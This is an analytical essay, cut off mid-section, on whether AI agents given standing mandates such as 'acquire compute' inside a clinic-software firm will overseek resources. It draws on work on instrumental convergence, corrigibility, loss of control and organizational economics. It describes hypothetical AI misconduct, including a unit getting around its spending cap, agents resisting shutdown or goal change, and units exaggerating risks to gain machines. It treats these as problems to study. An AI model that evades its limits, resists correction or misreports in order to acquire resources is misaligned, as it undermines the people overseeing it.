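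Drexler revisited his report after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He acknowledged that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would be harder to build. He also acknowledged that general agents might be closer than he had thought. But he still saw no persuasive case for preferring them, and he took the same models as evidence that a general system can fill a narrow role. Both men were partly right, since firms use one general model for many jobs and also give it narrow roles such as investigating outages.

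In 2019 Drexler could rely partly on missing abilities to limit a system, since an efficient translation system would be unable to plan a vehicle's route. A compute unit built on a language model could also negotiate, write software and draft a persuasive memo asking for a larger budget, so the firm has to limit it through its role and permissions. This fits the emphasis on authority and resources in *The Resource Frame*. The same essay notes that language models learn from the writing of people who pursue power and resources, and can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. Drexler thinks developers can modify these patterns more easily than they could an inborn drive. An instruction to acquire as much as possible might bring them out, but he doesn't test this.

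### The cake and the restaurant

Wentworth and Lorell begin with a person whose only goal, ever, is to bake one chocolate cake. The baker wouldn't care if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. Partway through, the baker finds there is no cocoa powder. Getting some is only a step toward the cake, so the baker must not smash the eggs or wreck the oven in the rush to the shop. These limits follow from the reason for the trip, so nobody has to state them. Someone who wanted cocoa for its own sake would not have that reason to spare the eggs.

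The example then moves to a restaurant, where a customer orders the cake from a cook who wants only the restaurant's long-term success. The cook doesn't know what people will order tomorrow, so has reason to avoid wasting ingredients or ruining a pan that another dish may need. The other cooks will lose time if the eggs aren't where they expect, so the cook puts the eggs back in their usual place or tells the others where to find them.

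Plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every dish, so they are convergent instrumental goals within the restaurant. A cook whose final goal is one particular cake might seize them early, as Bostrom's argument suggests. A cook who wants the restaurant to succeed instead leaves counter space free because everyone needs it, and wipes down a counter when that is a better use of the cook's time than of a colleague's.

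Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people understand, correct and stop it. They suggest that developers might even build a mind with no terminal goal, in which every goal has the limits that instrumental goals have. So far they have offered only thought experiments. They propose working out mathematically which limits a subgoal inherits, and training AI systems to solve problems alongside many copies of themselves to see whether the behavior appears.

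### What the compute unit loses

A unit told only to "acquire compute" is like the shopper who wants cocoa for its own sake, and it could harm the clinic firm while following its instruction. Cloud providers cap how many processors an account can run at once, so the unit could fill the firm's whole quota and leave the product team unable to start a test server. It could sign a three-year contract at an excellent price per chip and leave no money for the staff who help receptionists with the software. It would also have no reason to label its machines so others could find them, since labels don't add processors.

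If the unit bought compute to shorten patients' waits, each of these would count against the purchase. Like the planner, it would have a reason to hand back the 200 processors once the firm abandoned the missed-appointments model. The reliability unit might then accept an update with a small risk of a brief outage if the update saved every receptionist half an hour a day.

Knowing the purpose wouldn't be enough by itself. The cook can see the counter and hear the other cooks, but the compute unit might try to leave room for the product team without knowing how much the team needs. A shared calendar of planned tests could help more than a paragraph about patients.

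The argument also holds only if the cook really is working toward the restaurant's goals. A unit with "so that patients wait less" in its prompt may still judge its work by the number of processors and neglect wider constraints.

### Who benefits from the restraint

Wentworth and Lorell admit that the cook's consideration for others may not extend beyond the restaurant. A cook who wants only the restaurant's success might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. Similarly, a compute unit devoted to the clinic firm would leave quota for the firm's product team but might outbid a rival that schedules surgery for hospitals when both need compute.

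Their answer is to have the agent consider more people. Most people need some of the same things, such as money and working equipment, so an agent that didn't hinder anyone's efforts to get them would stay out of most people's way, whatever their ultimate goals. This works only if these convergent goals cover enough of what people care about. A patient who wants her medical history kept private isn't competing with anyone for resources, so an agent watching only for conflicts over resources could miss what matters to her.

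Scarcity is a further problem for the compute unit in particular. A cook can often finish the cake and leave the counter clean. But when chips are short, every processor the clinic firm rents is one that somebody else can't use, so the unit can't do its job without getting in someone's way. It would need a way to weigh the clinics' needs against strangers' needs, and the restaurant analogy doesn't provide one.

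### Does the line between means and ends hold?

Ngo has separately questioned the distinction on which Wentworth and Lorell's argument rests. He compares goals to genes. Evolution has no payload, meaning a set of genes that the others exist to pass on. A biologist could still predict quite a lot by treating a plant's chlorophyll genes as the payload, because they rarely change. They are stable because they came early, later genes adapted to them, and replacing them now would break too much. Ngo thinks human goals develop in a similar way, as strategies for early goals become entrenched and give rise to strategies of their own. He would describe a goal by how hard it is to replace and which other goals it has power over.

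For the clinic firm, the label "terminal" would then matter less than what depends on the compute unit. If the product team has designed its software around a steady supply of new processors, the mandate will be hard to drop even if the unit would accept the change at once.

Several people defended the distinction in response to Ngo. One pointed out that instrumental goals depend on beliefs. A person who eats spinach only because it is healthy may stop on learning that it isn't, whereas someone who likes chocolate doesn't need a belief about health to keep eating it. This seems a good reply, and Wentworth and Lorell may not need a sharper distinction. Their cook shows restraint because the cake matters only as far as it helps the restaurant. A goal can be more or less sensitive to its purpose, and the restraint would vary with that sensitivity.

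But Ngo also suspects that nobody can create a goal without making it terminal to some extent, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. If he is right, even a compute unit that knew about the patients might come to value processors partly for their own sake, which is close to the drift Merton described in officials.

A reply to Ngo proposes replacing "instrumental" and "terminal" with "managed" and "unmanaged". Its example is a mind that wants caffeine and starts a subprocess to get coffee. The coffee machine is broken, so the mind settles for tea. An unmanaged subprocess might keep pushing for a trip to the coffee shop. A managed subprocess works within a set domain, and its manager can block some of its options, change it without its consent or shut it down. The distinction is a matter of degree, though the author thinks most cases fall near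 one end or the other.

This is a practical way to look at the firm's units, because a coordinator can check permissions and shutdown controls without knowing a model's ultimate goals. But in the author's experience, close management that blocks a small range of thoughts or actions often disables a much larger range of useful ones. The author suggests choosing agents that already value honesty and cooperation, then trusting them with more freedom to act. The evidence is one person's observation of how minds work, so it can't establish how tightly a firm should manage its software. Still, a compute unit that could never consider spending above its cap might also never tell the coordinator that the cap was delaying each patient by an hour.

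### Narrow scope or a known purpose

Drexler doesn't object to an agent that knows a great deal. His translator may know all of chemistry, and he proposes AI models that predict human approval so that they can flag plans people would dislike. But he wants to avoid agents that pursue open-ended goals, and "shorter waits" is open-ended, at least until no patient has to wait. If all three units pursued it, the firm would have three more agents with a goal that is never complete. The compute unit might conclude that getting around its spending cap would benefit patients. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that the other units rely on the cap and that a good colleague stays predictable, but the firm would then be trusting the unit's judgment about how much predictability matters.

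A narrow order has its own weakness. Suppose the firm tells a helper to get 200 processors by Friday without saying why. The helper cancels the product team's reserved machines to make room in the quota, and delivers on time and under budget. Under Drexler's conditions, the lost machines would count against the result only if somebody had listed that side effect in advance or an approval model recognized it. A helper that knew and shared the purpose would have its own reason to leave the reservation alone.

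| | No shared purpose | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A job that ends | The helper gets 200 processors by Friday. Its spending has a ceiling, but it may disrupt other teams | The helper can also report that the firm no longer needs the processors |
| A standing mandate | The compute unit keeps buying, with no reason to leave money or quota for others | The unit has a reason to hold back, but may also find reasons to exceed its role |

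A firm can combine the two approaches by giving the helper a deadline, a budget and a sentence about the missed-appointments model. The approaches conflict when the helper thinks the order is wrong. If it decides on Wednesday that 400 processors would help patients more, Drexler's arrangement has it buy 200 and leave any further purchase to whoever revises the plan. Wentworth and Lorell's cook has more room to act on what the restaurant needs, which is useful if the cook is right but can be harmful if it is wrong.

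The one-line mandate gives the clinic firm neither protection. The compute unit's task never ends, and the unit has no reason to leave the last of the quota for the product team.

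## Whether an organization can seek resources when none of its units does so for its sake

The clinic firm keeps acquiring compute, but no agent in it buys compute to shorten a patient's wait. The compute unit buys it because that is its job, and the coordinator, which knows what the compute is for, doesn't buy any. Most of what AI safety researchers have written about resource-seeking concerns an agent that works out for itself that resources would help, so it isn't obvious how much applies to a firm like this.

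### Being useful and being pursued

The usual starting point is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. It is the claim that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its terminal goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He wanted to use the thesis for prediction, since someone who knew almost nothing about a superintelligence's terminal goal could still guess that it would try to get resources.

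Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes a claim about usefulness, which he calls Goal Realization, from a claim about what agents will do, which he calls Goal Pursuit. He thinks other writers have moved from the first to the second too quickly. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may leave a useful thing alone because getting it would mean giving up too much of something else it values.

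Arguments that AI could disempower humanity need an even stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Under this claim, many agents would pursue something like power so far that, if they succeeded, people would permanently lose control of their future. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

Thorstad doubts that anyone has argued successfully from usefulness to catastrophic pursuit. The clinic firm gets ordinary pursuit without such an argument, by putting two words in a prompt, so its compute unit doesn't have to notice that processors are useful. The unit's mandate also leaves out the competing goals that keep Thorstad out of the bank, although the model may have acquired some in training. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and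 asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. But that was a conversation about a monstrous act, which renting too many processors is not.

Simple agents have collected more than they could use without anyone telling them to. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained agents in a game with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents collected every key, though they could use only half of them. Thorstad thinks a language model is much less likely to make this mistake, since it can explain why keys without chests are pointless. The compute unit might also be able to explain why surplus compute is pointless, but its instruction is to acquire compute.

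### What the formal results predict

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is partly a response to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. Tarsney agrees that nobody had yet proved the general claim satisfactorily, and he tries to make precise the part he believes.

In Tarsney's model, an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, that end in one of a fixed set of outcomes. Each strategy assigns a probability to every outcome, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, he draws its preferences at random. The draw favors no outcome in advance and allows any pattern of preferences, except that the agent almost surely isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. The agent then maximizes its expected utility, the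 average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

If one position offers every lottery that another offers, and some more, this random agent is more likely to choose the first. When the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the position with the larger range with probability 1, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute can widen an agent's range in every direction, because they improve its chances at whatever it attempts. He admits that this is quite idealized.

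The clinic firm shows one reason for Tarsney's caution. More processors would widen the firm's options if they were free, but the compute unit has to buy them with money, which is also an all-purpose resource. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle every such trade-off, given so little information about what the agent wants. A small version of his example has four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a one-in-six chance.

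Neither position is more powerful for every goal. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster should choose the position that rules it out, because the other leaves a one-in-six chance of the disaster. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should choose the other position, which gives it a one-in-two chance of that outcome instead of one in three.

A long contract for processors might prevent a shortage at the clinic firm, while keeping the cash might let the firm back one promising idea. A planner would sometimes keep the cash. The compute unit's mandate requires it to choose processors every time, so an observer can predict its purchases from the mandate, without a theorem about power.

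Thorstad has a further objection to an older theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which counts the options open to an agent. In their model, most agents avoid being shut down because shutdown leads to no other state. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where all it can do is something harmless like counting sheep. By the same method of counting, most agents would enter Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike, the number of options isn't a good guide to its behavior. The same doubt applies to idle processors, since a firm with no work for them gains hardly any option from the two-hundredth that it didn't have with the first.

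Tarsney expects his results to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. They may predict little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want. Bostrom likewise allowed that agents may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources if they compete with others of similar powers or have no easy way to get those resources. A firm selling software to clinics operates in that kind of world, so the general theory gives only a weak reason to expect it to hoard chips.

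### Does the firm itself seek compute?

The organization arguably does seek resources for an instrumental reason, even if none of its units does. Somebody worked out that the booking software needs machines and set up a unit to buy them. The unit carries out that decision, much as a monthly transfer carries out a decision to save that a worker made at 25 and hasn't thought about since.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers definitions that suit this view. It distinguishes an entity, which sets goals, from the system the entity uses to achieve them. An entity can be a person, a group or a mixture of people and machines. A system can have subsystems, and a goal can have subgoals that exist to contribute to it. Under these definitions, the firm would be the entity and the compute unit a subsystem with a subgoal, whether or not the unit knows what the subgoal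 is for. This view also fits Drexler's concession that organizations would pursue convergent goals even if their services did not.

One could also deny that the firm seeks compute instrumentally, because that reasoning happened once, in the past, and nothing in the firm now checks whether the next processor serves another goal. Bostrom suggests that if advanced software agents could swap memories and skills, it might be better to tell them apart by their terminal goals than by their bodies or abilities. By that standard, if acquiring compute really were the unit's terminal goal, the unit would count as a separate agent that shares the firm's bank account.

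One could also argue that the question makes no practical difference. The rival that schedules surgery for hospitals finds the same processors taken and pays the same prices, whatever the reasons inside the clinic firm. A regulator worried about a shortage would count chips and ignore the reasons for buying them.

### The firm goes into furniture

Suppose the owners give up on shortening waits and decide to make waiting more comfortable. They hand the booking software to another company and start selling chairs. A dozen laptops would then provide all the compute they need.

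As with the abandoned missed-appointments model, a single agent that ran the whole firm and had accepted the new goal would stop buying processors and probably sublet the ones it had, while the compute unit would keep buying. The mandated firm's buying is less responsive to its top-level goal, even if both firms bought the same number of processors the week before the goal changed.

This weakens the claim that the structure preserves the founders' reasoning. The structure preserves the conclusion, "buy compute", but not the premise that the software needed it. A coordinator who reviews the mandates, if the firm has one, would also provide some check on the purchases. With quarterly reviews, the firm would still respond to its new goal, but up to three months late, and it would be paying for some of the processors until their contracts ran out.

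Chin and colleagues treat the ability to re-set goals as a condition of being in control. They also require subsystems' goals to be sufficiently aligned with the higher-level goal and with one another. The compute unit's goal was reasonably well aligned with the firm's until the owners chose chairs. That choice ended the alignment without changing anything about the unit.

The difference also matters to outsiders who want to bargain. The surgery rival might offer the clinic firm a program that does the same work on half the processors, in return for the other half. A planner would consider this a good deal. The compute unit would have a reason to refuse, since it would end up with fewer processors. After the move into chairs, the rival could expect a planner, but not the compute unit, to put its processors back on the market.

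The thought experiment slightly favors the single agent by assuming that it accepted the new goal. If shorter waits had been its terminal goal, Bostrom's argument about goal protection would give it a reason to keep the firm out of the furniture business. The compute unit would have no such reason, as long as its mandate stayed in place. The top-level goal of a firm built from mandated units might therefore be easier to change than a single agent's, though the units themselves might be harder to redirect.

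Chairs are also an extreme case, because compute is useful for so many goals that few real changes of plan make it worthless. If the firm had moved from booking software to reading X-rays, it would have needed more processors, and the compute unit's purchases would have looked farsighted. More often, the unit would buy the wrong amount of compute or buy it at the wrong time, which would be harder to spot.

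One advantage of mandates over free-ranging reasoning is that the units pursue only the means somebody listed. The clinic firm has no unit for political influence, patents or land, whereas a single agent reasoning from its goal could decide to seek any of these. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence might pursue such means in ways people would never think of, so that observers could predict the kind of thing it wanted but not what it would do. The firm's list has three items, and anyone with access to the prompts can read it.

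But the list limits only the units' purposes. The compute unit can still reason freely about how to get processors, and might find it needs a cheap electricity contract or an ally on the city council.

### How the mandates feed one another

The booking software, back in its original business, runs on 100 machines. The reliability unit has to prevent outages, so it asks for spares. The compute unit treats the request as demand, like any request from the product team, and buys the spares plus a margin in case demand keeps growing. The security unit now has more machines to protect, so it asks for additional machines to scan them and store their logs. Those machines can fail too, so the reliability unit asks for spares for them, and the compute unit again sees demand rising.

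Whether this growth stops depends on the proportions. Suppose the reliability unit asks for one spare for every four machines in the firm, whatever they do. The security unit asks for one scanning machine for every ten, and the compute unit keeps a margin of 15 for every hundred. Together, the three units ask for half as many machines as the firm already has. The firm grows from 100 machines to 150, then 175, and levels off at 200, with half of them running the booking software.

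| Spares the reliability unit wants | Total machines in the end | Share running the booking software |
|---|---|---|
| One for every four machines | 200 | 50% |
| One for every two machines | 400 | 25% |
| Three for every four machines | No limit | Falls toward zero |

Units' mandates can increase one another's demands without the total growing forever, but the total depends heavily on how cautious each unit is. If a bad outage leads the reliability unit to want twice as many spares per machine, the firm ends up with twice as many machines in total. No individual request would look strange, because each one responds to another unit's request.

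If the owners now switched to the chair business, the 100 machines running the booking software would have nothing to do. The firm could in principle give up the others too, since fewer machines need fewer spares and scanners. But none of the mandates requires a unit to give anything back. The firm could keep all 200 machines long after it had lost its last clinic, because the scanners would still need spares and the spares would still need scanning.

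The units can also restrain one another. Each idle machine gives attackers another target, so a good security unit would probably ask the compute unit to switch some off. The reliability unit might object to a hurried expansion, because changes cause outages. How much this restrains the organization depends largely on whether a unit finds it easier to get another machine or to persuade another unit to give one up, and getting one is easy when the organization has a unit whose whole job is to buy them.

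There is some indirect evidence that agents can produce a result nobody asked for while faithfully pursuing their assigned goals. Pierucci and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents in markets did this by dividing up products or competing less, without any instruction to do so. Those agents were rivals, though, and nobody has shown that agents with different mandates within the same firm would inflate its computing bill in the way described here.

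### Failures without a single culprit

Three well-known accounts from AI safety describe larger systems that go wrong without a single power-seeking machine in charge. None is about units with standing mandates, but they help explain why the clinic firm's owners might not notice the problem or be able to stop it.

Christiano (2019) begins *What failure looks like* by arguing that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure over a short time. He expects it to widen the gap between these and the goals people actually have. Police can reduce reported crimes without preventing crime, and an investor can grow richer on paper without gaining any real control over resources. In his scenario, people notice such problems and improve the measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct. In the clinic firm, the coordinator could see more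 processors, fewer outages and fewer break-ins every month and have no reason to look further.

Christiano also worries about patterns of behavior that expand their own influence. Training tries out many policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that sought influence would score well too, because good performance is a way to get influence. He thinks this could happen inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents, so dividing a firm into units wouldn't by itself prevent it. But his influence-seekers emerge by accident and look harmless at first, whereas the compute unit's drive to acquire compute is written in its prompt. A coordinator watching the compute unit might still miss a reliability unit that had learned to exaggerate risks because doing so got it more machines.

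*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) puts more weight on competition. In Critch's story, companies adopt AI management software because companies without it fall behind. They trade with one another faster and faster until they no longer need anything from people, and eventually they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. The story ends the same way when Critch changes the details, so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate instead of being left out. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to play out whichever agents carry out the steps. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who gave Critch input on the concept, explains that roles, such as producer and consumer, account for the outcome better than particular agents do.

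Critch advises against treating such a process as an agent and would look instead for the feedback that keeps it going. The clinic firm's coordinator could test for this feedback by abolishing the compute unit and watching the total number of machines. If the reliability unit started renting its own machines and the total climbed back to 200, removing one buyer would not be enough, and the coordinator would have to change how the units' requests depend on one another.

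An objection to Critch's story is that he doesn't explain how production becomes the companies' goal if their AI managers are really working for the shareholders. That objection doesn't apply to the clinic firm, because somebody wrote down its units' goals. The firm's problem is also easier to fix, since one coordinator can rewrite three prompts in an afternoon, while nobody in Critch's story can call off the competition. Competition even works against the problem here, because a rival that ran similar software on 120 machines could charge the clinics less. Mandates would be most likely to keep inflating one another in a firm with plenty of money and few competitors.

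*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and are freer to ignore them. If AI systems took over most of the work, people could lose their influence everywhere, even if no system set out to take it and each went on doing what its users asked. At the extreme, almost all economic activity might go into AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure.

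Their argument suggests that the clinic firm lost an informal check when it automated its purchasing. Human buyers would have heard about the chairs over lunch, and one of them would surely have asked what all the processors were for. No rule required anyone to ask, so a firm replacing its buyers could easily fail to notice the loss.

A firm operates on a much smaller scale than a society and, unlike a society, can go bankrupt and lose its customers to other firms if it wastes enough money. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, also points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The clinic firm's units could accumulate machines without becoming more capable.

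Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check. They argue that the links between these systems don't naturally favor human interests, and that using one to restrain another can simply move the problem from one to the other. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs, for example, those people come to depend on the government. The clinic firm could have the same problem if it required the security unit to approve every purchase. This might well stop the compute unit from overbuying, but the security unit, whose mandate doesn't mention patients either, would then decide what the product team could run.

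## The case for single-purpose units, with limits on how much they pursue

The compute unit overbuys mainly because its mandate has no upper limit. A firm could add a limit and still keep a separate unit for each job. Economists and organization theorists have found advantages in separate jobs, and firms already have rules for deciding how much computing, reliability or security is enough.

### One cause each

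In a trial, the defense lawyer defends the client and the prosecutor builds a case against them. Neither has the job of finding the truth, although the trial exists to find it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers a reason why an organization might divide the search for information this way.

Suppose the clinic-software firm must decide whether to expand, cut or keep its computing capacity. Slow pages at busy times would be evidence for expanding, and idle processors for cutting. If the firm finds both or neither, it keeps its current capacity. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that an organization can verify a decision more easily than the information behind it, so it has to tie the investigator's reward to the decision. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides then looks the same as one who finds nothing.

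In an invented example, each search costs the investigator $120 worth of effort and has a 40% chance of finding evidence. If one investigator searches both sides and gets a bonus whenever the firm changes its capacity, two successful searches cancel out and the bonus is lost. The bonus has to reach $1,500 before searching both sides pays as well as searching only one. At that level, the investigator collects $720 on average for $240 worth of work. An investigator who could search one side first and found evidence would stop there rather than risk losing the bonus.

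The firm could instead hire two investigators and pay one only if it expands and the other only if it cuts. A bonus of $500 is then enough, because each investigator earns it 24% of the time and so collects $120 on average, which is exactly what the search costs. Together they do the same work as a single investigator for a third of the money. If the chance of finding evidence were 50% or more, no bonus of this kind would persuade a single investigator to search both sides.

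AI agents don't need bonuses, and a firm can read their logs to see where they looked. The argument applies most clearly when a firm trains or selects agents according to the decisions they bring about, but it may not depend entirely on paying for decisions. In *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, partisan agents still cost less than impartial ones when the employer can pay for the information itself. The employer does have to keep its promises, since Dewatripont and Tirole assume a decision maker who can commit to payments that depend on the outcome, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) note in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*.

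Beniers and colleagues found that when searching takes time, an advocate whose rival has already found evidence can no longer win and can only bring the decision back to the status quo. To keep that advocate searching, the employer must also pay when the status quo is kept, so an advocate may be paid without having done anything. Having the advocates search in turn reduces this waste but slows the decision. Most European governments prepare their budgets this way, with spending ministries arguing for more money before the finance ministry looks for cuts. The clinic firm could have its compute unit make a request and then send a second agent to look for idle processors.

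Tirole (2023) adds in *Socially Responsible Agencies* that advocates need a referee, such as a prime minister who settles disputes between ministries. The theory therefore supports a compute unit that argues for more compute to a coordinator who also hears the case against it. The clinic firm's compute unit doesn't fit this arrangement, because nobody argues against it and it signs the contracts itself.

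Tirole also gives other reasons for keeping public agencies' missions narrow. In work with Dewatripont and Ian Jewitt, he found that adding tasks typically reduces an agency's total effort. An agency with several missions can also excuse a failure at one by pointing to its work on another. He accepts that a narrow mission can fit badly when something unforeseen happens, and thinks central banks were right to go beyond their usual role in a banking crisis. A compute unit would have the same problem if its cloud provider went bankrupt and the firm needed legal help more than processors.

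### A few goals at a time

An organization that gives everyone all its goals may leave nobody able to change anything. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) demonstrated this with simulated firms. Each firm makes 24 yes-or-no decisions, divided among four departments. Every decision affects every goal by a random amount, so a change that raises sales might lower quality. In each of 250 rounds, a department tries reversing one decision and keeps the change only if no goal suffers.

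Performance started at about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Firms with one goal reached about 0.66 and firms with two reached about 0.58, but firms with eight made no progress. If a change is equally likely to help or hurt each goal, it has a one in two chance of passing with one goal and a one in 256 chance with eight. Most firms with eight goals therefore start with no acceptable change among their 24 decisions.

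Ethiraj and Levinthal then gave each department only one or two goals but still scored the firm on all its goals. Departments sometimes damaged one another's results, but the firm improved overall. It also helped to give the whole firm one goal and ignore the rest, or to change the goal every so often, as the equipment maker Komatsu did when it moved from quality to costs in the 1960s. All these methods worked about equally well with four goals, but with eight, dividing them among departments worked best because every goal had a department pursuing it.

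The advantage shrinks when departments depend heavily on one another, as the clinic firm's units do. It also depends on managers being unable to weigh goals on a common scale. Ethiraj and Levinthal acknowledge that the problem would be trivial if managers could add up a decision's effects on sales, quality and everything else, but they cite much psychological evidence that people are bad at this. A language model might be better at the arithmetic, although it would still need to know how much sales matter compared with quality.

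The simulation also fits some of the clinic firm's units better than others. The simulated firms are scored on their average performance across goals, so doing better on any goal counts as good in itself. That describes fewer outages reasonably well, but not more processors, which cost money and help only through what people do with them. The result is therefore a reason to let a reliability unit concentrate on reliability, but not a reason to buy processors without limit.

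### Obeying a mistaken order

In 1993, Dayan and Hinton tried an extreme version of divided goals in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*. They modeled a reinforcement learning program, which tries actions and learns which ones bring rewards, on a feudal estate. The program had several levels of managers, and only the lowest level could act. Each manager set tasks for the level below and had full control over that level's rewards and punishments.

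The program had to find a goal in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. A high-level manager was responsible for a large area, its subordinates for quarters of that area, and so on down. If a manager ordered a subordinate to go south when the goal was to the north, the subordinate earned its reward by going south and got nothing for going north, even if it reached the goal. Dayan and Hinton called this reward hiding. They also hid information, so a subordinate didn't know what task its manager had received from above.

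This lets the lower levels learn useful skills before the program has found the goal. A subordinate that has learned to go south reliably will be useful when south is the right direction. The feudal program started more slowly than an ordinary one because it wasted many moves, but then learned to reach the goal much faster. The same pattern appeared when the researchers moved the goal, since the program had already learned how to get around the maze. The researchers advised caution about the comparison because they had made little effort to tune either program.

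The arrangement can work because the manager, rather than the subordinate, is punished when an order doesn't satisfy the manager above, and so learns to give better orders. Each order also ends when the subordinate reaches a new area and hands back control, and a time limit stops the subordinate if the order is impossible. An order to "acquire compute" has no such end point, and the coordinator who wrote it may never be penalized for processors that sit idle.

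Dayan and Hinton conceded that a subordinate who knew the higher-level task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager, but thought that giving every subordinate this knowledge would defeat the purpose, because each would then face a problem as large as the whole maze. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, later applied this hierarchy of managers and subordinates to several agents acting at once. Agents rewarded for meeting their manager's subgoals performed better, and especially scaled better, than agents sharing one reward. This required an adequate set of subgoals to choose from, which the clinic firm would have to supply.

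### How many processors are enough?

Even a perfectly obedient compute unit needs to know when to stop acquiring processors. Suppose C processors are worth 200√C dollars a day to the clinic firm, and each costs $10 a day to rent. Each additional processor is then worth less than the one before. The first adds $200 a day, the hundredth about $10, and the four-hundredth about $5.

The firm's net gain from C processors is 200√C − 10C. It is highest where the value of one more processor, 100/√C, equals its $10 price. That happens at 100 processors, which are worth $2,000 a day and cost $1,000, for a net gain of $1,000.

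A unit told to get as much compute as it can with a budget of $4,000 a day will rent 400 processors. They are worth only $4,000 a day to the firm, so it gains nothing. This might be hard to notice, since the unit has stayed within its budget and 400 processors are worth twice as much as 100. A coordinator would have to compare the last processor's value with its price to see that the unit should have stopped at 100.

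The simplest remedy is a fixed target of 100 processors, which works until the firm's needs change. Suppose a clinic chain leaves and the value of computing falls by half, to 100√C. The 100 processors are now worth only the $1,000 they cost. A unit told to buy until another processor is worth no more than its price would cut back to 25 and keep a gain of $250.

| Instruction | Processors at first | Net gain per day | Processors after value halves | Net gain per day |
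|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get as many as $4,000 will rent | 400 | $0 | 400 | −$2,000 |
| Keep 100 | 100 | $1,000 | 100 | $0 |
| Rent until another is worth only its price | 100 | $1,000 | 25 | $250 |

The fixed target also costs the firm $250 a day if value rises by half. The firm should then have 225 processors and gain $2,250, but with 100 it gains only $2,000. Small changes cost much less. If value falls by a tenth, keeping 100 processors costs the firm only $10 a day, probably less than paying somebody to recalculate the target.

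People often work toward something like a fixed target anyway. Theories of organizational decision-making hold that managers look for improvements when results fall below a level they consider acceptable, and stop once they find something good enough. *Structuring the situation* (Greve, 2023) reports that more than 200 studies support this, but most concern whole firms and their profits, and there is little evidence on how employees treat goals assigned by someone else. So a firm can't assume that even a human purchasing office would stop by itself.

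### A price in place of a purpose

To follow the better rule, the compute unit has to know the shadow price of a processor. A resource's shadow price is how much one more unit of it would improve the firm's top-level goal, expressed in money. The provider's price list doesn't include this figure.

Suppose one more processor rents for $10 a day and would save patients 30 minutes of waiting a day. If the firm values each minute at 50 cents, the processor is worth $15 a day and the unit should rent it. At 20 cents a minute, it is worth only $6 and the unit should not. The unit can make both decisions correctly without knowing anything about patients, but whoever sets the value of a minute has to know about them.

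The shadow price can differ from the market price. Suppose the cloud provider limits the firm to 64 processors. At that number, one more would be worth $12.50 a day, although the market price is still $10. The firm should be willing to pay up to the extra $2.50 a day to raise the limit by one processor.

The compute unit could use this number as a transfer price, which is the price one department charges another. If it charged the other units $12.50 a day for each processor, and each unit had a sensible budget, they would together ask for about 64. The product team would get the processors it valued most, and the reliability unit would have to decide whether another spare was worth the price. This would also dampen the loop in which spares and scanners each create a need for more of the other, because each request would cost the unit that made it.

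Wentworth and Lorell's cook works out limits from knowing the restaurant's purpose. Prices can supply some of the same limits. When the quota is nearly full, the internal price rises, and the compute unit has a reason to leave room for the product team even if it knows nothing about the team's plans. If the firm switched from booking software to selling chairs, its processors would lose almost all their value, and a unit following the price rule would give them up as fast as its contracts allowed, without anybody rewriting its instructions.

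The coordinator has to set the budgets, though. If it gives the reliability unit unlimited money, the unit will pay any internal price, and the firm will again buy spares without end. Transfer prices divide up the decision about how much computing is worth, but somebody still has to judge how much each unit's work helps shorten waits.

Tirole describes a similar problem in Dutch competition policy. The competition authority, reviewing an agreement to close coal-fired power stations, estimated that closure would cost consumers €75 million a year. Closure would not have reduced total carbon emissions, because Europe caps them, but the authority also calculated the benefit as if it would and arrived at €30 million. Tirole concludes that such an agency needs to be given a carbon price. Otherwise competition experts have to decide for themselves how much a ton of carbon matters. A compute unit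 that chose its own value for a minute of waiting would be in the same position.

### An allowance for outages
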